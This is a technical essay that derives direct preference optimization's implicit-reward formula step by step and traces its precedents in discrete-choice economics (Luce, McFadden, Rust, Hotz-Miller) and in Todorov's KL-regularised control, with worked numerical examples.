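# Direct preference optimization's reward reparameterization and its precedents in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

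## What DPO does, and what counts as a precedent

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback in fewer steps. That procedure first trains a separate model to score answers, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. DPO instead calculates the score from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate scoring model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model gives the answer, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it.

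Developers adopted DPO within months. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. In *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course, he adds Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 from late 2025, though he thinks DPO is a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

Versions of DPO's log-ratio appeared earlier in the theory of choice, in control theory and in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to keep its behaviour random as well as to collect reward. Identifying which parts of DPO were new requires examining each step of its derivation.

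### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A language model is a policy because it gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A reward function $r(x,y)$ gives better responses higher numbers. Nobody knows how to write down such a function for helpfulness or good style. Getting the numbers directly from people is also difficult. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, so they asked for choices between responses instead. Such a choice is usually recorded as a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses, and a mark on the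 response that the person preferred.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a reward difference of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

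The last ingredient is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). It is infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

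### The two-stage method

Ziegler and colleagues set the pattern that DPO later shortened. They started from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, had it write four continuations of a text, and asked people to pick the best. In the first stage they fitted a reward model, a network that outputs a single number, to these choices by maximum likelihood, using the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. In the second stage they trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current model, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. From each score they subtracted a penalty, so that the training aimed to maximise

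$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. This is the KL-regularised objective. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it.

They used the penalty to reward variety and to keep the policy away from text on which the reward model's scores are meaningless. In the style tasks, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only the style. Five thousand comparisons were enough for those tasks, while the main summarisation models used 60,000. Each PPO run used two million sampled responses. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable. It involves several networks, and the language model has to generate text throughout training.

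### The derivation in four steps

Step 1 solves the KL-regularised objective exactly. Fix a prompt and suppose that $\pi$ may be any probability distribution over responses. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function,

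$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ repairs it, at the cost of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ on which $\pi$ has no influence. What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired denominator, and by Gibbs' inequality the minimum falls where the two coincide:

$$\pi^\ast(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

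The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rafailov and colleagues credit this closed-form optimum to earlier work. It is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the 24-token continuations in the style experiments, the sum has about $10^{113}$ terms.

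Step 2 takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Step 1 goes from a reward to the policy that is best for it. Step 2 uses two lines of algebra to go from a policy to a reward for which that policy is best. Step 2 requires a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. The first term on the right-hand side is the implicit reward, and the second is as hard to compute as before.

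Step 3 gets rid of it. The partition function depends on the prompt and not on the response, so when two responses to one prompt enter the Bradley-Terry formula, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and the subtraction removes it:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

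The cancellation would fail for responses to different prompts, or under a choice model in which something other than the difference of rewards mattered.

Step 4 turns the formula into a training procedure. Since $\pi^\ast$ is unknown, the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ takes its place, and one adjusts its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ be their implicit rewards under the model in training, so that $\hat r_w = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)$ and likewise for $\hat r_l$. The loss to minimise, averaged over the recorded pairs, is

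$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big].$$

This loss is logistic regression on a difference of log-ratios. Each preference pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the trained model and under the reference model. A developer can compute the reference values once, before training starts. Training requires no text generation and no second network to fit. For each pair, the gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. The weight is large for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly and small for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. But the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, and Lambert notes that both probabilities can fall during training, the rejected one by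 more.

DPO still learns a reward model, as Lambert stresses, but that model is implicit in the policy. In the conference version of the paper, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that their approach "bypasses the reward modeling step", which could suggest that DPO has no reward at all. In the later revision, they wrote more accurately that it avoids "an explicit, standalone reward model".

### A worked example

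Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 | 0 |
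| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 | 2 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.137$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. Adding $\log Z = 1.143$ to the log-ratios gives back the original rewards, as step 2 requires.

The optimal policy balances reward against the KL penalty. A policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty. One that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.609, which leaves 0.391. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.375 and a penalty of 0.232, which leaves 1.143. This is again $\beta\log Z$, the maximum value of the objective. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the penalty for departing from the reference, and the optimal probabilities become 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732.

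Response A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though its reward is above the average under the reference policy and people would choose it over B 73% of the time. A response's probability rises only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, and A's reward is 0.143 below that threshold.

The rewards for C and A differ by 1, and so do their log-ratios, 0.857 and −0.143, so either column gives a 73% probability that people choose C over A. DPO starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where every log-ratio is zero and each response in a pair is equally likely to be chosen. Training then makes the log-ratios differ. At $\pi^\ast$, the updates from C–A comparisons cancel because 73.1% favour C and raise its log-ratio relative to A's with weight 0.269, while the other 26.9% favour A and have the opposite effect with weight 0.731. With enough comparisons among all three responses,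 and a model that can represent any distribution over them, the loss is therefore smallest at the policy that the two-stage method is meant to find.

### Decision processes and soft values

Steps 1 to 4 treat a whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which an agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. Much of the older work concerns agents that act many times, usually in a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a rule for the probability of the next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

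Text generation also fits this setting. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each new state is the old one with the chosen token appended. The two-stage method was an odd hybrid because its reward model scored complete responses, as in a bandit, while PPO worked token by token, with a penalty at every token and the reward model's score only at the last.

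An agent that acts repeatedly has to weigh what an action earns now against what it makes possible later. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward, KL penalties included, after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The soft value function $V(s)$ is the same quantity before the action is chosen. The two define each other:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

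where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is zero once the process has ended. The optimal policy is $\pi^\ast(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big)$, which is step 1 over again with $Q$ in place of the reward.

Older papers often have no reference policy and give a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, in place of the KL penalty. The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then drops out of the sum, and $V$ becomes a plain log-sum-exp of $Q$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives that version with ordinary calculus. It sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each action's probability to zero, using a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and substitutes the resulting exponential back into the objective. For tasks of fixed length, the entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy, because the two differ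 only by a constant. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues keep the reference policy but move it into $Q$ by adding $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which leaves $V$ unchanged.

The word "soft" distinguishes this value from the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the value of its best action. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the log-sum-exp as a "soft" maximum that becomes more like the hard maximum as rewards grow. Shrinking $\beta$ has the same effect. In the example, the soft value is 1.143 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.351 at $\beta = 0.5$, and it approaches 2, the reward of the best response, as $\beta$ goes to zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the log-sum-exp is identical to the social surplus function in Daniel McFadden's earlier theory of discrete choice.

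The three responses can also be treated as a small decision process. Suppose A and B begin with the token *p* and C begins with *q*, so the reference policy writes *p* with probability 0.8, and the reward arrives at the end. After *p*, the reference policy continues to A with probability 0.625 and to B with probability 0.375, so the soft value is $\log(0.625\,e^{1} + 0.375\,e^{0}) = 0.729$. After *q*, only C is possible, and the soft value is 2. The soft value at the prompt is $\log(0.8\,e^{0.729} + 0.2\,e^{2}) = 1.143$, which equals $\log Z$ because the term that DPO cancels, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the soft value of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues remark that the normalising term can be interpreted as a soft value function.

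In the sequential setting, two responses share a prompt, but after the first differing token they are in different states, whose soft values (0.729 and 2 in the example) differ and so do not cancel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) likewise notes that the normalising terms of partial responses do not cancel as $Z(x)$ does. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues recover the DPO loss by summing a sequential form of step 2 over all the tokens of a response, which leaves only the soft value of the shared prompt to cancel. That sequential form also has a history in control theory.

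### The test for precedents and predictions

An earlier work counts here as a precedent only for the steps it contains. For example, the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues is a precedent only for step 1. In one experiment, they used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges, so the reward was known, and they wrote down the optimal policy in the form of step 1. They estimated that policy's reward by sampling continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then compared PPO against the estimate. They did not use the formula to learn a reward, and they continued to fit reward models and policies separately.

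An earlier result can count as a precedent even if its notation differs from DPO's. Its author may minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, fix $\beta$ at one, or call the reference policy a prior, a baseline or the passive dynamics. A formula with an entropy bonus covers the corresponding KL formula only when the reference policy is uniform, so it counts as a precedent only for that case. An earlier result did not necessarily influence a later one, since two groups can derive the same equation independently.

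DPO's later failures need a separate test, based on what had been published before May 2023. A failure counts as stated earlier if someone had already described it for the same mathematical object. For example, comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call a well-known problem of this family of choice models. A failure counts as derivable but unstated if it follows from formulas and assumptions already in print, but nobody had drawn the conclusion. It counts as unforeseen if it depends on something the older formulas leave out, such as how training a neural network on one response changes the probabilities it gives to others.

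The middle category is the easiest to misuse, because so much looks derivable in hindsight. A failure belongs there only if the derivation is short and does not rely on later experiments. Even then, calling it "unstated" is a judgement about a large and scattered literature, and a single overlooked paper could move it to the first category.

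## 1952 to 1993: reading values off choice probabilities

Step 2 of DPO's derivation infers rewards from a policy's probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 already allowed that inference for people choosing between two options. Over the next four decades, psychologists and economists extended the inference to any number of options, and then to decisions with consequences that last for years.

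### Utilities behind the choices

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If diners order soup twice as often as salad from a short menu, they also do so from a long one. If we pick any option $a_0$ as a standard and give each option the weight $w(a) = p(a)/p(a_0)$, the axiom implies that these weights are the same on every menu. An option's probability is then its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. Writing $v(a) = \log w(a)$ turns this rule into a softmax, $p(a) = \exp(v(a))/\sum_b \exp(v(b))$. Adding the same constant to every $v(a)$ changes no probability, so the probabilities determine the values only up to a constant.

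The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails when options resemble each other. Later textbooks illustrate his objection with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half its fleet blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the red and blue buses are equally likely, and the axiom requires the car to remain as likely as the red bus. Each option therefore gets a probability of one third, although the commuter has no reason to drive less.

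Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model (1974) gave the softmax a basis in economics. A person in situation $x$ gets utility $v(x,a) + \varepsilon(a)$ from option $a$. The first part depends on things an economist can observe, such as fares and travel times, and the second is a taste that only the person knows. The person always takes the option with the highest total, so the choice looks random only from outside. If the hidden tastes are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail, then the choice probabilities are a softmax of $v$. When the Gumbel distribution has a scale of one, taking logarithms and subtracting removes the denominator:

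$$\log p(a\mid x) - \log p(a_0\mid x) = v(x,a) - v(x,a_0).$$

For another scale $\beta$, the left-hand side is multiplied by $\beta$. At a scale of 1, if a commuter takes the bus 80% of the time and drives 20% of the time, the bus is worth $\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 = 1.386$ more to them than the car.

Hidden tastes have the same effect on choices as the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if tastes average zero overall, the average hidden taste for an option when the person chooses it is $-\beta\log p(a\mid x)$. Averaging this over the person's choices gives $\beta$ times their entropy. Rawat and Rust find hidden tastes a more natural explanation for people's behaviour, since it is unclear why anyone would value randomness in their own choices.

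### Solving the problem inside every guess

McFadden's model deals with single choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended it to a sequence of choices by Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could replace a bus's engine with a rebuilt one for about $8,000 or keep the old one, which became more expensive to run and more likely to fail as its mileage grew. Rust had maintenance records for 162 buses and used ten years of monthly data on 104 of them to estimate the costs as Zurcher perceived them, including the goodwill lost when a bus broke down.

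If mileage were all that mattered in Rust's model of bus engine replacement, the best rule would be to replace every engine at a fixed cutoff. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that the model could then never explain why Zurcher replaced one engine at 20,000 miles and kept another at the same mileage. In the actual records for one group of 37 buses of the same make and model year, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 121,300 to 387,300. Rust therefore added unobserved shocks with a Gumbel distribution, as in McFadden's model.

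The value of an action now includes its consequences. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below one, which makes later rewards count for less, and a shock scale of one,

$$v(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big], \qquad V(x) = \log\sum_a \exp\big(v(x,a)\big).$$

These are the soft Q-function and soft value function with no reference policy. Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a set of cost parameters, and the inner loop solves the two equations for every mileage level, which gives the probability of replacement at each one. The outer loop then calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions are under those probabilities, adjusts the parameters, and repeats. The inner loop takes a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, each step of the usual solution method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states.

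In a footnote, Rust described his task as the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, which starts from an objective and derives the best replacement rule. He started from the decisions and worked back to the objective. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which has the same aim.

### Hotz and Miller's inversion

In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) proved that the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible for a broad class of shock distributions. With Gumbel shocks, the inverse is the log-odds formula above, except that $v$ now includes future payoffs. An economist can therefore estimate value differences from how often people in similar circumstances choose each action, without running the inner loop to solve for the best behaviour first.

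Their first example is a couple who decide in each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible and rules out further births, so its value is easy to calculate from the children the couple already have. The value of waiting is harder because it depends on all the later decisions. But the softmax implies that

$$V(x) = v(x,a_0) - \log p(a_0\mid x)$$

for any action $a_0$. If $a_0$ is sterilisation, the first term on the right is known and the second comes from the share of similar couples who choose it. The value of waiting is then this period's utility plus the discounted average of next period's $V$, with and without a birth. Nobody has to work backwards from the end of the couple's life.

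Hotz and Miller applied the method to married couples in a 1975 American fertility survey, who could choose sterilisation, a temporary method of contraception or none. They judged that the earlier approach would have required too much computation for a model with so many possible family histories.

The shortcut needs less computation but more data. Rawat and Rust note that its estimates are less precise than those of the nested method because the observed frequencies are noisy. The data also have to cover every relevant situation. If nobody in the sample took an action in some situation, that action's estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Hotz and Miller recognised that empty or sparse categories could make the simple version of their estimator unusable, and proposed averaging over similar histories to fill the gaps.

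### What choices leave undetermined

The choice probabilities do not determine the reward, even when they are known exactly. Suppose an engine is either new or old. Next month's engine will be old if the superintendent keeps the current one and new if the superintendent replaces it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the superintendent replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones each month. Keeping a new engine is therefore worth $\log 0.9 - \log 0.1 = 2.197$ more than replacing it, while for an old engine the two actions are worth the same.

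These numbers compare total values, including the future. Separating out the immediate reward takes one more assumption for each state, usually that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known. Let replacement be the anchor, with a reward of zero. Since it always leads to a new engine, the formula for $V$ gives

$$V(\text{new}) = 0.9\,V(\text{new}) - \log 0.1 = 23.026, \qquad V(\text{old}) = 0.9\,V(\text{new}) - \log 0.5 = 21.416.$$

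Keeping an old engine has the same total value as replacing it, $0.9 \times 23.026 = 20.723$. Of this, $0.9 \times 21.416 = 19.275$ comes from the future, which leaves an immediate reward of 1.448. The first row of the table shows the result for both states. The second row uses "keep" as the anchor instead, and the third uses no anchor and sets the reward to the logarithm of the choice probability.

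| Assumption about the reward | Keep new | Replace new | Keep old | Replace old | Predicted share of old engines replaced in a bus's last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing earns 0 | 3.646 | 0 | 1.448 | 0 | 19% |
| Keeping earns 0 | 0 | −1.668 | 0 | 0.529 | 63% |
| Reward is $\log p(a\mid x)$ | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 50% |

All three rewards reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, but their predictions differ once circumstances change. If the company is about to scrap a bus, the future no longer matters, and the predicted share of old engines replaced that month ranges from 19% to 63%, depending on the reward.

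Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with the general result. When the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, two reward functions that lead to the same choices can differ only by reward shaping, a change built from differences between state values. Knowing the reward of one action in each state then determines all the others. The number of assumptions has to match the number of states because $S$ states and $A$ actions give $SA$ unknown rewards but only $S(A-1)$ independent choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one. The engine example has four unknown rewards and two independent choice probabilities.

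Kang regards the anchor as a harmless convention that doesn't limit the preferences a model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about describing behaviour in the original environment, since every row of the table fits it equally well. But economists usually estimate rewards to predict the effect of a new tax or technology, and a wrong anchor can make those predictions wrong.

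### The same model in machine learning

Kang also proves that the economists' model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent. If the Gumbel shocks have a mean of zero and a scale of one, and the entropy bonus has a weight of one, a given reward produces the same soft Q-function and policy in both models, so one cannot tell from records of states and actions whether an agent has hidden tastes or a preference for randomness.

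*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses this equivalence to build a method from standard tools. The 2025 paper starts from the reward in the last row of the table, $\log p(a\mid x)$. Under this reward every soft value is zero, because the exponentials of the log-probabilities sum to one. The paper then converts it into a reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation. The normalisation can either be an anchor or fix the average reward in each state, $\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,r(x,a) = g(x)$, where the analyst chooses the weights $\mu$ and the target $g$. Fixing the average helps when no single action has a known reward or when people rarely take the action that would be the natural anchor.

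The method first trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from its state, which gives an estimate of $\log p$. It then uses repeated regressions to solve

$$q(x,a) = \log p(a\mid x) - g(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid x')\,q(x',a')\Big].$$

This is an ordinary evaluation problem for an agent that follows $\mu$, with no softmax or maximum. The reward is $q(x,a)$ minus its $\mu$-weighted average in that state, plus $g(x)$. In the engine example, with replacement as the anchor, the equations again give 1.448 for keeping an old engine. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network method that needs a fixed anchor, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

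The paper also proves that the second stage is unnecessary for comparing policies in the original environment. Any reward consistent with the observed choices, including $\log p$ itself, gives the same difference in value between two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

### How close this comes to DPO

For a uniform reference policy, these economists had the softmax of step 1, the inversion of step 2, and the algebra of step 3, in which subtracting two log-probabilities removes the normalising sum. In sequential problems, their formula $\log p(a\mid x) = v(x,a) - V(x)$ is a form of the log-ratio identity, as writing out the definition of $v$ shows.

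These studies applied the inversion to a different kind of data from that used in direct preference optimization. Zurcher's records and the fertility survey contain people's own choices, not comparisons of two outcomes made on behalf of a third party. Applying the same method to a language model's training examples would mean maximising the probability of the responses in the data. With no restriction on the reward, this is imitation, which language-model developers call supervised fine-tuning.

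There was also no reference policy, and adding one changes what the softmax implies. Suppose the commuter's reference probabilities are one half for the car and one quarter for each colour of bus, and all three have the same reward. The closed-form optimum then equals the reference, so the car keeps its probability of one half. Similarly, an answer that a language model can word in a hundred ways doesn't gain probability merely because it has more wordings.

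The largest difference is that DPO combines two logit models. One describes the labeller, who chooses between two responses according to their rewards. The other describes the optimal language model, which distributes probability over all possible responses according to the same rewards and the reference policy. Equating the reward differences in the two models gives

$$\frac{p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi^\ast(y_1\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^\ast(y_2\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

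Luce, McFadden, Rust, and Hotz and Miller each used a single logit model, which described the person choosing. DPO uses two, one for the labeller and one for the language model. If the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, the two coincide, and the optimal language model gives each response with the probability that the labeller would choose it from all possible responses. A smaller $\beta$ makes the language model more decisive than the labeller. For example, if the labeller prefers one response to another 73% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between the two by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

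## 2006 to 2012: control with a KL penalty, and its inverse

The economists' models had no reference policy. Todorov introduced one to control theory in 2006 with *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, which describes an agent that starts from a system's natural behaviour and incurs a KL-divergence penalty for changing it. His solution is step 1 of DPO's derivation applied to each decision in a sequence, and it implies a formula that links the log-ratio at each decision to the reward.

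### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent picks from a list of actions such as "left" and "right". Todorov dropped the list and let the agent, or controller, choose the probabilities $u(x'\mid x)$ directly. The passive dynamics $p(x'\mid x)$ describe how the system moves when the controller does nothing. Each step has a cost of

$$q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

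where $q(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$. Without the second term, the best choice would be to jump to the cheapest state every time, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, point out. The controller also can't make a move that has zero probability under $p$, so it can't teleport to its goal.

In the 2006 paper, the control is a log-ratio. The controller picks a number $c(x')$ for each possible next state $x'$, and the system moves to $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x)\exp(c(x'))$. Todorov interprets $c(x')$ as a price that the controller offers before the move. Afterwards, the controller pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The average payment is the KL divergence.

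Text generation fits this framework exactly. The passive dynamics are the reference model's next-token probabilities, and choosing probabilities for the next token is the same as choosing them for the next state.

### The log-ratio identity

Let $v(x)$ be the cost-to-go, the expected total cost from state $x$ onwards under the best control. It satisfies

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\left[\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)\exp(-v(x'))}\right].$$

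The expectation has the same form as the one in step 1, with $-v(x')$ in place of $r/\beta$. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, solves it with the argument that section 1 gave for DPO. With the normalising sum

$$G(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)\exp(-v(x')),$$

the minimum is at

$$u^\ast(x'\mid x) = \frac{p(x'\mid x)\exp(-v(x'))}{G(x)}, \qquad v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and using the second to replace $\log G(x)$ gives

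$$\log\frac{u^\ast(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)} = -q(x) + v(x) - v(x').$$

If we write the reward as $r = -q$ and the soft value as $V = -v$, the right-hand side becomes $r(x) + V(x') - V(x)$, which is the log-ratio identity with $\beta = 1$. For other values of $\beta$, we divide the state costs by $\beta$. Todorov published the identity in 2009 as a product, $u^\ast(x'\mid x) = \exp(-q(x))\,p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')/z(x)$, where $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$.

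Suppose a state with $q = 0.2$ has two possible next states, which are equally likely under the passive dynamics and have costs-to-go of 0 and 1. Then $G = 0.684$ and $v(x) = 0.2 + 0.380 = 0.580$.

| Next state | Cost-to-go $v(x')$ | Passive probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | $v(x) - v(x')$ − log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.2 |
| Expensive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0.2 |

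The last column shows the state cost recovered from either next state. In Todorov's example, a coin toss has a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the optimal bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. Forcing tails every time would have a control cost of $\log 2 = 0.693$, while the optimal bias has a total cost of 0.380, which includes both the control cost and the expected cost of heads.

Adding up the identity along a whole path cancels every intermediate value:

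$$\log\frac{u^\ast(\text{path}\mid x_0)}{p(\text{path}\mid x_0)} = v(x_0) - \text{total state cost of the path}.$$

In terms of rewards, the log-ratio of a complete path is its total reward minus $V(x_0)$, and $V(x_0)$ is $\log Z$. In the three-response example from section 1, writing the token *p* has a log-ratio of $0.729 - 1.143 = -0.414$, and continuing from *p* to A has a log-ratio of $1 - 0.729 = 0.271$. When these are added, the 0.729 cancels and leaves −0.143, the log-ratio of A in the earlier table. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues relied on this cancellation in 2024. Todorov's 2009 paper contains the path formula in product form, so anyone comparing two paths from the same starting state could have removed $V(x_0)$ by subtracting one log-ratio from the other.

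Todorov had other uses in mind. Exponentiating $v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x)$ gives

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x'),$$

which is a linear equation in $z$, whereas the usual equation for the cost-to-go contains a minimum over actions. He used it to find shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times faster than with standard dynamic programming. Hilbert Kappen had independently found a version for continuous time and space in 2005, according to Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*.

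Neu and Gómez also used the fact that the optimal policy changes smoothly with the costs. They studied a controller that learns each round's state costs only after it has acted. If it always uses the best policy for the average of past costs, its total cost after $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed policy by an amount of order $\log^2 T$. The previous bound grew roughly as $T^{3/4}$.

### What the identity needs

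The main restriction of Todorov's framework is that the controller and the system's own noise must be able to cause the same moves. This excludes, for example, a robot that can only push itself forwards but that wind can blow sideways. For such systems, one has to treat actions separately from next states and average $V(x')$ over the next states that an action might lead to. Text generation doesn't need this averaging, since appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text.

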